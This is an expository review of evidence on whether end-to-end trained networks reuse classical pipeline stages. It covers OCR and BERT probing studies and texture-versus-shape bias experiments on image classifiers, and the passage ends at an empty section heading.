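# Non-human strategies in end-to-end trained networks: evidence against the rediscovery of engineered stages

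## The claim that networks rediscover engineered stages, and how it can fail

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from examples. In end-to-end training, an algorithm adjusts all the values together using only the inputs and the correct final answers, with no labels for the steps in between. Networks trained this way now read documents, recognise objects in photographs and answer questions about text. Engineers used to handle the same tasks with a chain of hand-designed steps, called engineered stages, each of which passed its result to the next. For example, one stage might cut a word into letters before another named them.

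The rediscovery claim, which some researchers hold, is that a network trained end to end learns to compute the engineered stages internally and use them, even though it isn't explicitly trained to. If this is true, people can study a network by looking for steps they already understand. But a network may instead reach correct answers by a method no designer would have chosen, in which case a good test score is weaker evidence of how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

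### Reading a line of text, with and without stages

Document reading has one of the clearest chains of engineered stages. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the usual design. A field locator finds the relevant region of the page. A segmenter cuts that region into images of candidate characters, a recogniser names and scores each candidate, and a postprocessor uses knowledge of the language to select the most plausible string.

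Handwritten characters are hard to cut apart because they touch. The standard segmenter therefore proposed far more cuts than necessary and used the recogniser's scores to choose which combination to keep. To train that recogniser, somebody also had to label the badly cut pieces, and LeCun and colleagues asked whether the right half of a split "4" should count as a "1" or as no character. Engineers tuned each module on its own, assembled the system and then adjusted some settings by hand. LeCun and colleagues thought this procedure almost certainly fell short of the best result.

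They proposed training the whole system to minimise a single document-level measure of error. Their own cheque reader kept its modules, so the designers still chose to include a recogniser and a language component, and training tuned them jointly. Later networks dropped the modules. A network that learns only from images of text and their transcripts is not told to mark a cut, identify a single character or consult a list of words. It may still develop something similar internally, but experiments have to test this.

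*Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan, 2018) describes an early experiment in which a network relearned part of an engineered stage. The researchers trained it to transcribe 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*, giving it each line as a series of strips two pixels wide, with no character boundaries marked. They then tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, both in their original form and with the letters in random order. A network that identified every letter from its shape alone would do equally well on both. Shuffling the letters raised the share of wrong characters from 0.5% to 2.9% in Arial Narrow, but only from 2.4% to 2.6% in Comic Bold. Tests on strings of increasing length showed no further benefit from context beyond five characters. The network had evidently learned which letters tend to occur together, which is a rough,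 short-range version of the old postprocessor.

### The claim about BERT

The best-known statement of the rediscovery claim concerns sentence analysis. The classical pipeline first identifies each word's class (noun, verb and so on), then parses the sentence to find its grammatical structure, and then labels entities such as people, places and organisations. Next it assigns semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally it resolves coreference, determining whether two expressions refer to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for these stages inside BERT, a language model that learned from 3.3 billion words of English, mainly by filling in missing words, without any grammatical labels. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers. Each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector, or list of numbers,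 for every word or word fragment.

Tenney and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal values to test whether they carry some piece of information. They froze BERT so that it could not adapt to the test, and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words in question, such as those of a phrase and the verb when the task was to name the phrase's role, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

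They used two measures to assign a task to a layer. In one, the probe drew on a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights itself; the average layer number under those weights indicates where it found the useful information. The other measure used a series of probes. The lowest had access only to the vectors that enter the network (layer 0), the next had layer 1 as well, and so on upwards. Write Δ(ℓ) for the gain in score from adding layer ℓ. The "expected layer" of a task is then

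Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums running from layer 1 to the top.

If layer 1 added 6 points, layer 2 added 3 and layer 3 added 1, the expected layer would be (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10, or 1.5.

The probes identified word class lowest in the network, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. The paper's abstract also lists entities between parsing and roles, but they fit the order poorly because the probes could label many entities correctly from layer 1 and the rest only gradually over the higher layers. Two other tasks that concern meaning were spread almost evenly across the network. Individual sentences could also break the order. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the lower-layer probes labelled Toronto a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing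 that "he smoked". Tenney and colleagues were much more cautious in the paper than in its title. They called the work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it.

The measured order of the stages depends on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that some labels concern neighbouring words and others concern words far apart, and that for several tasks the expected layer rises with this distance. Grammatical links had a lower expected layer than entities at every distance they compared, but the pooled averages reverse if the test set contains long links and short entity names. They could obtain 196 different orders of seven tasks by changing only the mix of distances. Niu, Lu and Penn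 (2022) also re-examined the probes and found no conclusive support for a layered pipeline.

Grammar does tend to become readable in earlier layers than meaning. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the classical order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, though the information is more widely spread across layers than a neat pipeline would suggest. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They compared the vectors of sentences that share a grammatical pattern and of sentences that share a meaning. Similarity of grammar was high in every layer, while similarity of meaning was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. They describe this as a partial confirmation. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) finds signs of early grammar in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen,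 Gemma and Llama, but only weak signs that meaning emerges late. That grammar tends to come first is a much weaker claim than that the network has separate stages, each taking the result of the one before.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

All these measurements concern what a researcher can read out of a network. A probe is not part of the network, and it can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network produces its answers.

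A probe may be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. To check for this, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) also trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels assigned to each word form. Only the margin by which a probe beats this control counts as evidence. In 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, probes could read inflection, such as tense and number, at nearly every depth with a clear margin. They could also identify the base word in the early layers, often with over 80% accuracy, but there the margin was close to zero.

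A probe may also pick up a correlated property instead of the one of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with word class. Even when the information is present, the later layers may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes for properties such as verb tense did about equally well whether or not the model's training task required the property.

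To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change or remove something inside the network and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a simple classifier to predict a property from the vectors, deleted the directions in the vectors that the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions, since any damage to the vectors might make the predictions worse.

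With the original words visible in the input, BERT predicted 94.12% of them correctly. Deleting coarse word class cut this to 61.92%, while the random control cut it to 89.65%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. Yet deleting phrase-boundary information left word prediction at 94.21%, slightly above its starting value of 94.00%. The information was present, but the word-prediction step did not use it. This result holds only for that point in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and deleted the information in the middle layers, phrase boundaries did matter somewhat.

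The same method gave a result that fits poorly with the pipeline. With the words visible, probes could detect word class in every layer of the 12-layer BERT, but deleting it hurt performance most in layer 11, by which point a pipeline in the classical order would no longer use it.

Interventions can also mislead. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and found that the deletion method removed much more than its target. For grammatical links, random deletions on the same scale did more damage than the targeted ones. With a gentler method, deleting coarse word class lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 86.87%, while the random control stayed at 94.05%. BERT therefore uses word class, but the effect is about seven points rather than thirty-two. Dobrzeniecka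 and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries.

Recent models can also encode information without reliably using it. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person who leaves is John, although Mary is the nearer noun. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested Qwen3-14B Instruct on sentences like this. A probe recovered the right person every time, but the model chose the correct paraphrase in only 58% of cases. The model scored 96% when the nearest noun was the right answer, so it had little trouble with the task itself. The benchmark has just 48 items, half of them like the example above, and the probe's score is the best over all layers, which inflates it.

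### Shortcuts

Critics of end-to-end networks usually say that they take shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by placing decision rules in nested sets, and illustrates these with a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones like "answer star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set holds the rules that fit the training pictures, some only by memorising them. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass the ordinary test, on new pictures from the same source. In the example, this set includes at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location (the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other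 two corners). The innermost set is the intended solution, here the rule based on shape, which still works when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails when conditions change. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned location, and its performance fell to chance when location no longer matched the category.

This definition is based on performance on different sets of data, not on what happens inside the network, so it cannot be used to determine whether an engineered stage is missing.

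### Five possible findings

A case that seems to count against rediscovery can turn out in any of five ways.

| Finding | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Present and used | The network computes what the stage would compute, and its answers depend on the result | A probe succeeds, and removing the information harms the answers more than a comparable random change |
| Computed in another way | The network does the work of the stage by a different procedure | An account of the actual procedure, with interventions that confirm it |
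| Present but unused | A researcher can read the information, but the answers do not depend on it | A probe succeeds, and removing the information changes nothing |
| Absent | The network reaches its answers without the information | Good probes fail, or the network never received the input that the stage needs |
| Undecided | Tests have identified the cue behind the answers, and nobody has established what else the network computes | Tests of behaviour alone |

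*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads in modern models that read documents. These heads are the components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on at each step of its output. The study identifies the heads that point to the image patch containing the text the model is about to write. In the model GLM-OCR, disabling the heads for tables lowered a table-accuracy score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.903, while disabling random heads in the same layers lowered it by 0.032. In two general-purpose models, many of the reading heads also find and copy passages in plain text. Reading in these models looks like a series of look-ups in which the model finds the next patch, copies its content and moves on. This process would not require the model to cut the whole line into characters first. But finding the right patch is part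 of what a segmenter does, and the study did not search for character boundaries, so it does not show that the segmentation stage is absent.

Absence is the hardest of the five to establish, because a probe may fail to find a stage only because the researcher chose the wrong probe. The strongest evidence comes from networks that answer correctly after the part of the input that the stage needs has been removed. Even that evidence applies directly only to those networks, and a network given the full input might still use the stage.

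Many striking reports belong in the undecided row, as the stars and moons example shows. Suppose a network adds up two signals, giving location three points and shape one. On the training pictures the two always agree. If a star appears in a moon's corner, location outweighs shape and the network answers "moon". When stars and moons are distributed at random over the four corners, the network is right half the time, the same score as a network that cannot detect shape at all. But when a star appears in the centre of the picture, where location favours neither answer, the network uses shape and gets it right. Reliance on an odd cue, even when accuracy falls to chance, therefore shows only that the cue outweighs the others under the test conditions, not that the network lacks the others.

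### Engineers' methods and people's methods

"Non-human" can mean that a network works differently from a system an engineer would have built, or differently from a person. The old segmenter made surplus trial cuts and scored every combination to work around the limits of the recognisers of its day. Its designers did not offer it as a theory of how people read. A network without such a step departs from the engineers' design, but how much it differs from a human reader remains an open question.

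Geirhos and colleagues warn against what they call the same strategy assumption, the tacit belief that a system which performs as well as people must work as people do. They add that matching the human strategy is not always the goal. In medicine, for example, the aim may be to do better than a doctor. The kind of evidence needed depends on the comparison. To show that image classifiers favour texture where people favour shape, researchers can give the same pictures to both and compare the answers. To show that a language model adds numbers without carrying digits from column to column, they have to examine the model's internal computations.

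## Recognising objects from texture and small patches

An engineer might write a program that recognises a bicycle in a photograph by finding edges, grouping them into parts such as wheels and a saddle, and then checking that the parts fit together into the outline of a bicycle. Many researchers have assumed that image networks learn this procedure on their own, which is the rediscovery claim applied to vision. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this assumption the shape hypothesis. They cite a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote that the middle layers of a network recognise parts of familiar objects and that later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts. The dispute is about the final step of assembling the parts, where their arrangement matters as well as their presence.

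Most of the evidence concerns convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. The early layers of a CNN apply small filters at every position in the picture, so each value they compute depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine neighbouring values, so their outputs depend on increasingly large regions. The usual training set is ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers report either top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct category the network ranks first, or top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct category it ranks in the top five.

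### A network that adds up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot assemble parts. They started from ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters, which combine neighbouring values, with 1-by-1 filters, which do not. Each value in the top layer therefore depends only on a small square of the picture. They made three versions, called BagNets, with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the largest square covers about 2% of the picture and the smallest less than 0.2%.

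A BagNet examines each patch separately and gives it a score for every category. It then averages the scores over all the patches. If s(c, p) is the score that patch p gives to category c, and there are N patches, then

score of c = (1/N) · Σ s(c, p), summed over all patches p.

The model outputs the category with the highest average score across the patches. The average is the same whatever order the patches are in, so their arrangement cannot affect the answer. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture containing only five loose wheels, which would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

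BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the shift to deep learning. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for the 9-pixel version and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most ImageNet images can therefore be classified without working out how an object's parts fit together.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had determined a classification. The best evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often a patch showing fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. Other useful patches showed beaks, eyes and legs. These are small pieces of shape, so a network that relies on patches doesn't necessarily rely on texture in the ordinary sense,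 such as fur or bark.

BagNets also resemble the "bag-of-features" systems that engineers built before deep learning. These were the most successful systems of their time for large-scale object recognition, and they counted the local features in a picture while ignoring where each one appeared. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. So a network that works like a BagNet differs from human vision and from the edges-to-outline procedure, but it is close to the systems that engineers actually used.

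Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNets, and the answer varied with the network. VGG-16, an older CNN with 16 layers, was the closest to BagNets. When they scrambled pictures into textures that kept roughly the same local statistics, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. However, the scrambling algorithm matches statistics from a network's own hidden layers, which favours the network over people.

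In another test, Brendel and Bethge covered several patches of a picture one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts. Deeper networks also depended less on the patches that mattered most to a BagNet. When the 100 most important small squares were covered, about 13% of the picture, the average probability for the leading category fell to 0.19 in VGG-16 but only to 0.39 in ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a strategy similar to a BagNet's "at least in part".

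### Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four CNNs in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the local patterns of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

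Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers translated their 1,000 categories into the 16. The result is a single number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

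Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

To test whether the network's design was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its top-5 accuracy on new stylised pictures was 79.0%, compared with 48.9% for the 33-pixel BagNet and 10.0% for the 9-pixel BagNet after the same training. The ordinary design could therefore learn to use larger structures when small patches were no longer enough.

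The network trained on stylised pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a standard network takes a shortcut, learning little beyond textures if textures are enough to classify the images.

### Silhouettes, outlines and rearranged parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19 on pictures that people can recognise from shape alone. VGG-19, the better of the two, had the right category among its top five for only 2 of 20 glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings. By the same measure, it was right on 20 of 40 solid black silhouettes. Changing the colours, which would hardly affect a person's recognition, reduced this to 7 for white silhouettes on black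 and 9 for red on white.

They also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as classification by texture, but the original counts barely support this. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape 5 times, the texture 4 times and neither 31 times. It gave the texture a higher probability than the shape in 23 of the 40 pictures, but most of those probabilities were very low.

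The experiment that bears most directly on the assembly of parts used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of each one, which preserved most of the local edges but destroyed the overall outline. VGG-19 still ranked the right category among its top five for all but one silhouette, a shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named only 23% correctly, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. In the reverse experiment, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People still recognised the objects easily, but the network failed to.

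Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks use local pieces of contour but have no access to an object's global shape. Six silhouettes and one network are too little evidence for that conclusion. On average, the network assigned the right category 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact, so rearranging the parts had some effect. Baker and colleagues also describe the possibility that a network contains shape information that stronger cues overshadow, which they call the latency problem.

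### Why the same network can favour either cue

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such hidden information. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on ordinary photographs, then trained probes to read either the shape or the texture category of cue-conflict pictures from the networks' internal values. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, but the network's own answers matched the shape of only 16.3% of the pictures.

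The gap suggests that much of the shape information in the network never affects its answer. Hermann and colleagues also found that shape became harder to decode in the last layers, possibly because the classifying part of the network removes it. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the probe was trained on cue-conflict images and the network was not. The probe may also have used small pieces of contour instead of a complete outline. Hermann and colleagues did not remove the shape information from the network, so we don't know whether its answers depend on it.

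They also investigated where the preference for texture comes from, and found that the design of a CNN does not force it. When they trained networks from scratch to name the shape in pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks learned this at least as easily as naming the texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of many copies of a different small letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" differed only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

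Much of the preference comes from how researchers prepare the training pictures. They usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. Such a piece often shows plenty of fur but only part of the animal's outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger pieces and also randomly distorted the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise. Each row of the table below adds one change to those in the rows above it.

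| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + pieces of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The design of the network mattered much less. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, left the shape bias almost unchanged (20.2% compared with 23.2%). Networks that neuroscientists had modelled on the primate visual system had no stronger a shape bias than others. Hermann and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs may differ mainly because they see different data. The accuracy loss of more than five points in the table also shows that texture is useful on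 ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds with similar outlines.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that CNNs prefer texture, which many researchers had treated as an established fact for several years. They argue that cue conflict tests measure which cue determines a network's answer when two cues disagree, but that it matters more how much the network depends on each cue in a normal picture. A cue may determine the answer in a conflict just because it is more conspicuous.

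They have three further objections to the way Geirhos and colleagues set up the experiment:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. It also brings over colours and small pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may be a response to one of these.
- The borrowed texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from all over the picture, so this gives texture an advantage.
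- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, removed colour by turning the pictures grey, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the tiles. A 3-by-3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, leaves many parts of an object intact, so they treated it as a test of global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too, so they treated it as a test of local shape. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

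The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
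| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. The modern training recipe, which includes stronger distortions of the training pictures and far more training, raised the share kept after the shuffle to 62% without changing the network's design. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that training matters more than design. But EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe and kept only 24%, so such recipes don't always help.

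Comparisons between networks and people within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Even a network that relied equally on shape and texture would be expected to show a larger loss after shuffling.

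The choice of photographs may also have affected the results, because Burgert and colleagues mostly selected those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories. But the network lost more than a third of its accuracy when smoothing removed about half the texture, so it clearly depends on texture too, and the paper's title is too strong.

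Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew only these seams onto the original, unshuffled pictures. With a 4-by-4 grid, the seams alone reduced the relative accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 81%, and shuffling reduced it to 55%. With an 8-by-8 grid, the figures were 54% and 7%. The seams therefore account for roughly 40% to 50% of the loss. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, they account for about 80% with the 4-by-4 grid and 68% with the 8-by-8 grid.

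Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others. Some networks may do better on altered pictures because their training included similar ones, such as pictures with parts covered up. The human participants saw each picture only briefly and chose from a small set of categories.

Their method also works on images for which cue conflict makes little sense. They trained ResNet-50 on five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial and satellite images. The medical networks tended to depend on colour, which matters in diagnosing skin conditions and reading stained tissue, although this varied between datasets. The networks for aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture than the other networks did, and also on colour. An engineer would probably make the same choice, since a field or a residential district has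 a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline. Reliance on texture therefore does not indicate a non-human strategy in every task.

### What the shape-bias number hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that cue conflict is unreliable, and they show that many of its pictures are hard to recognise. In one, the texture of an elephant completely hides the shape of a keyboard. When they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in their original paper that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

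Suppose a person had no preference and gave shape and texture answers in proportion to how often people can recognise each. Their shape bias would be 78/(78 + 42), or 65%, not 50%. Geirhos and colleagues measured 95.9%, which is still far above 65%, so people do seem to prefer shape, but less strongly than that score suggests.

Kim and colleagues' second criticism concerns the formula. Suppose that one network names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The calculations are

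8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

Two networks can both have a shape bias of 80% even if one recognises neither the shape nor the texture in nine pictures out of ten and the other always recognises one of them. A network's shape bias can also rise when it gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

The usual scoring makes this harder to notice because it counts only the experiment's 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbit is not one of the 16, its answer is scored as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 categories, CNNs trained on ImageNet named the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape bias of these networks is therefore calculated from about a quarter of the pictures.

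Kim and colleagues instead use separate pictures for shape and texture. The shape pictures show white contours of objects with a distinctive form, such as an hourglass, on a black background. The texture pictures contain rearranged patches from inside objects with a distinctive surface, such as a strawberry or a cheetah. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. A network's score for each picture is 1 divided by the correct category's rank among all the network's categories, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The network's average score on the shape pictures is its shape sensitivity, and its average on the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity.

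The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. One ResNet-50 in the study had learned to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures was 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that it was much better at using shape. But it was worse than the ordinary network at recognising both shape (a sensitivity of 0.43, compared with 0.56) and texture (0.50, compared with 0.57).

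Kim and colleagues also object that Burgert and colleagues' removal method does not fully account for fine texture and still depends on ratios. The first point is fair, since half the texture survives the filter. The second matters less, because Burgert and colleagues also report accuracy on the unaltered pictures, which lets a reader tell a network that recognises very little from one that recognises a lot. That accuracy is between 86% and 97% for all the observers in the table above.

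A third criticism rests on an experiment in which Kim and colleagues tested whether each method detected a change in three ResNet-50 networks whose training was meant to promote shape. Their own method did, but the removal method of Burgert and colleagues indicated a shift towards texture. This is a reason for caution about the removal method, but the test assumes that the training had the intended effect, which is partly what such methods are meant to determine. Kim and colleagues' method is also limited because its shape and texture pictures show different objects, so the two sensitivities are better for comparing networks than for deciding which cue a single network prefers.

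### Larger models

CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. It kept 76% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, the same as people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions encourage a network to rely on meaning instead of surface detail. But DeiT, which learned from ImageNet without captions, kept 73%, so captions may explain only a small part of the improvement over older networks.

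Kim and colleagues tested several versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures without captions or labels. All favoured shape on the new pictures. On the old cue-conflict pictures, most of the OpenCLIP versions showed no clear preference. In both families, the versions that were more sensitive to shape and to texture also classified ImageNet more accurately. Again, networks trained without captions gave much the same results as networks trained with them.

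These models are far larger than the CNNs of 2018, but they are still components that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Neither study tested the assistants of 2026 that discuss pictures in conversation. But the results do show that networks trained end to end need not depend on texture and small details as strongly as early CNNs did.

### Is the assembly stage missing?

BagNets are designed without a stage that relates the positions of an object's parts, yet they still classify most ImageNet pictures correctly. They are the clearest case of an absent stage in image recognition, but the finding applies to ordinary networks only if those networks work in the same way.

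The shuffling experiment probably can't rule out that ResNet-50 recognises objects as a BagNet does, by adding up scores from small patches. Shuffling an image's 37-pixel tiles in a 6-by-6 grid cost the basic ResNet-50 almost three quarters of its accuracy, whereas it would not affect a network that merely added up the scores of separate tiles. But a BagNet's patches overlap, and many would cross the boundaries between tiles. About 61% of 9-pixel patches would fall entirely within one tile, but only about 2% of 33-pixel patches would. A 33-pixel BagNet would therefore probably do badly as well, though Burgert and colleagues did not test one.

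The control experiment with the seams is more informative. If a network relied only on very small patches, drawing the seams should do nearly as much damage as shuffling, because both would spoil only the patches that touch a seam. With the 8-by-8 grid, however, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when the seams were drawn and 7% after shuffling, so it must use relations between points more than a few pixels apart.

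On Kim and colleagues' contour pictures, shape sensitivity was 0.05 for the 9-pixel BagNet, 0.24 for the 33-pixel BagNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. VGG-16, the network that Brendel and Bethge had found most similar to a BagNet, scored 0.55. Texture sensitivity followed the opposite order, at 0.80 for the 33-pixel BagNet, 0.67 for VGG-16 and 0.57 for ResNet-50. BagNets are therefore good evidence that a network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches, but they are a poor model of ordinary networks, because even the older ones can use contours that extend well beyond a 33-pixel patch.

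A network can use longer contours without checking that all the parts of an object are in the right places. After the 3-by-3 shuffle, which cuts the picture into nine large pieces and rearranges them, the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy and people kept 97%. For most of these photographs, neither needed the correct arrangement to choose among 16 categories. The shuffle is therefore a weak test of the ability to assemble an outline, since people who have that ability can also recognise a dog from its head alone.

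Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes are a better test, because people failed without the outline but VGG-19 mostly succeeded. The results suggest that older CNNs gave little weight to the overall arrangement of parts. Whether ordinary networks have an assembly stage is still undecided, though. To settle this, researchers would have to remove only the information about how the parts are arranged, as Elazar and colleagues did with word class in BERT.

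## Image features that predict the label but that people cannot see

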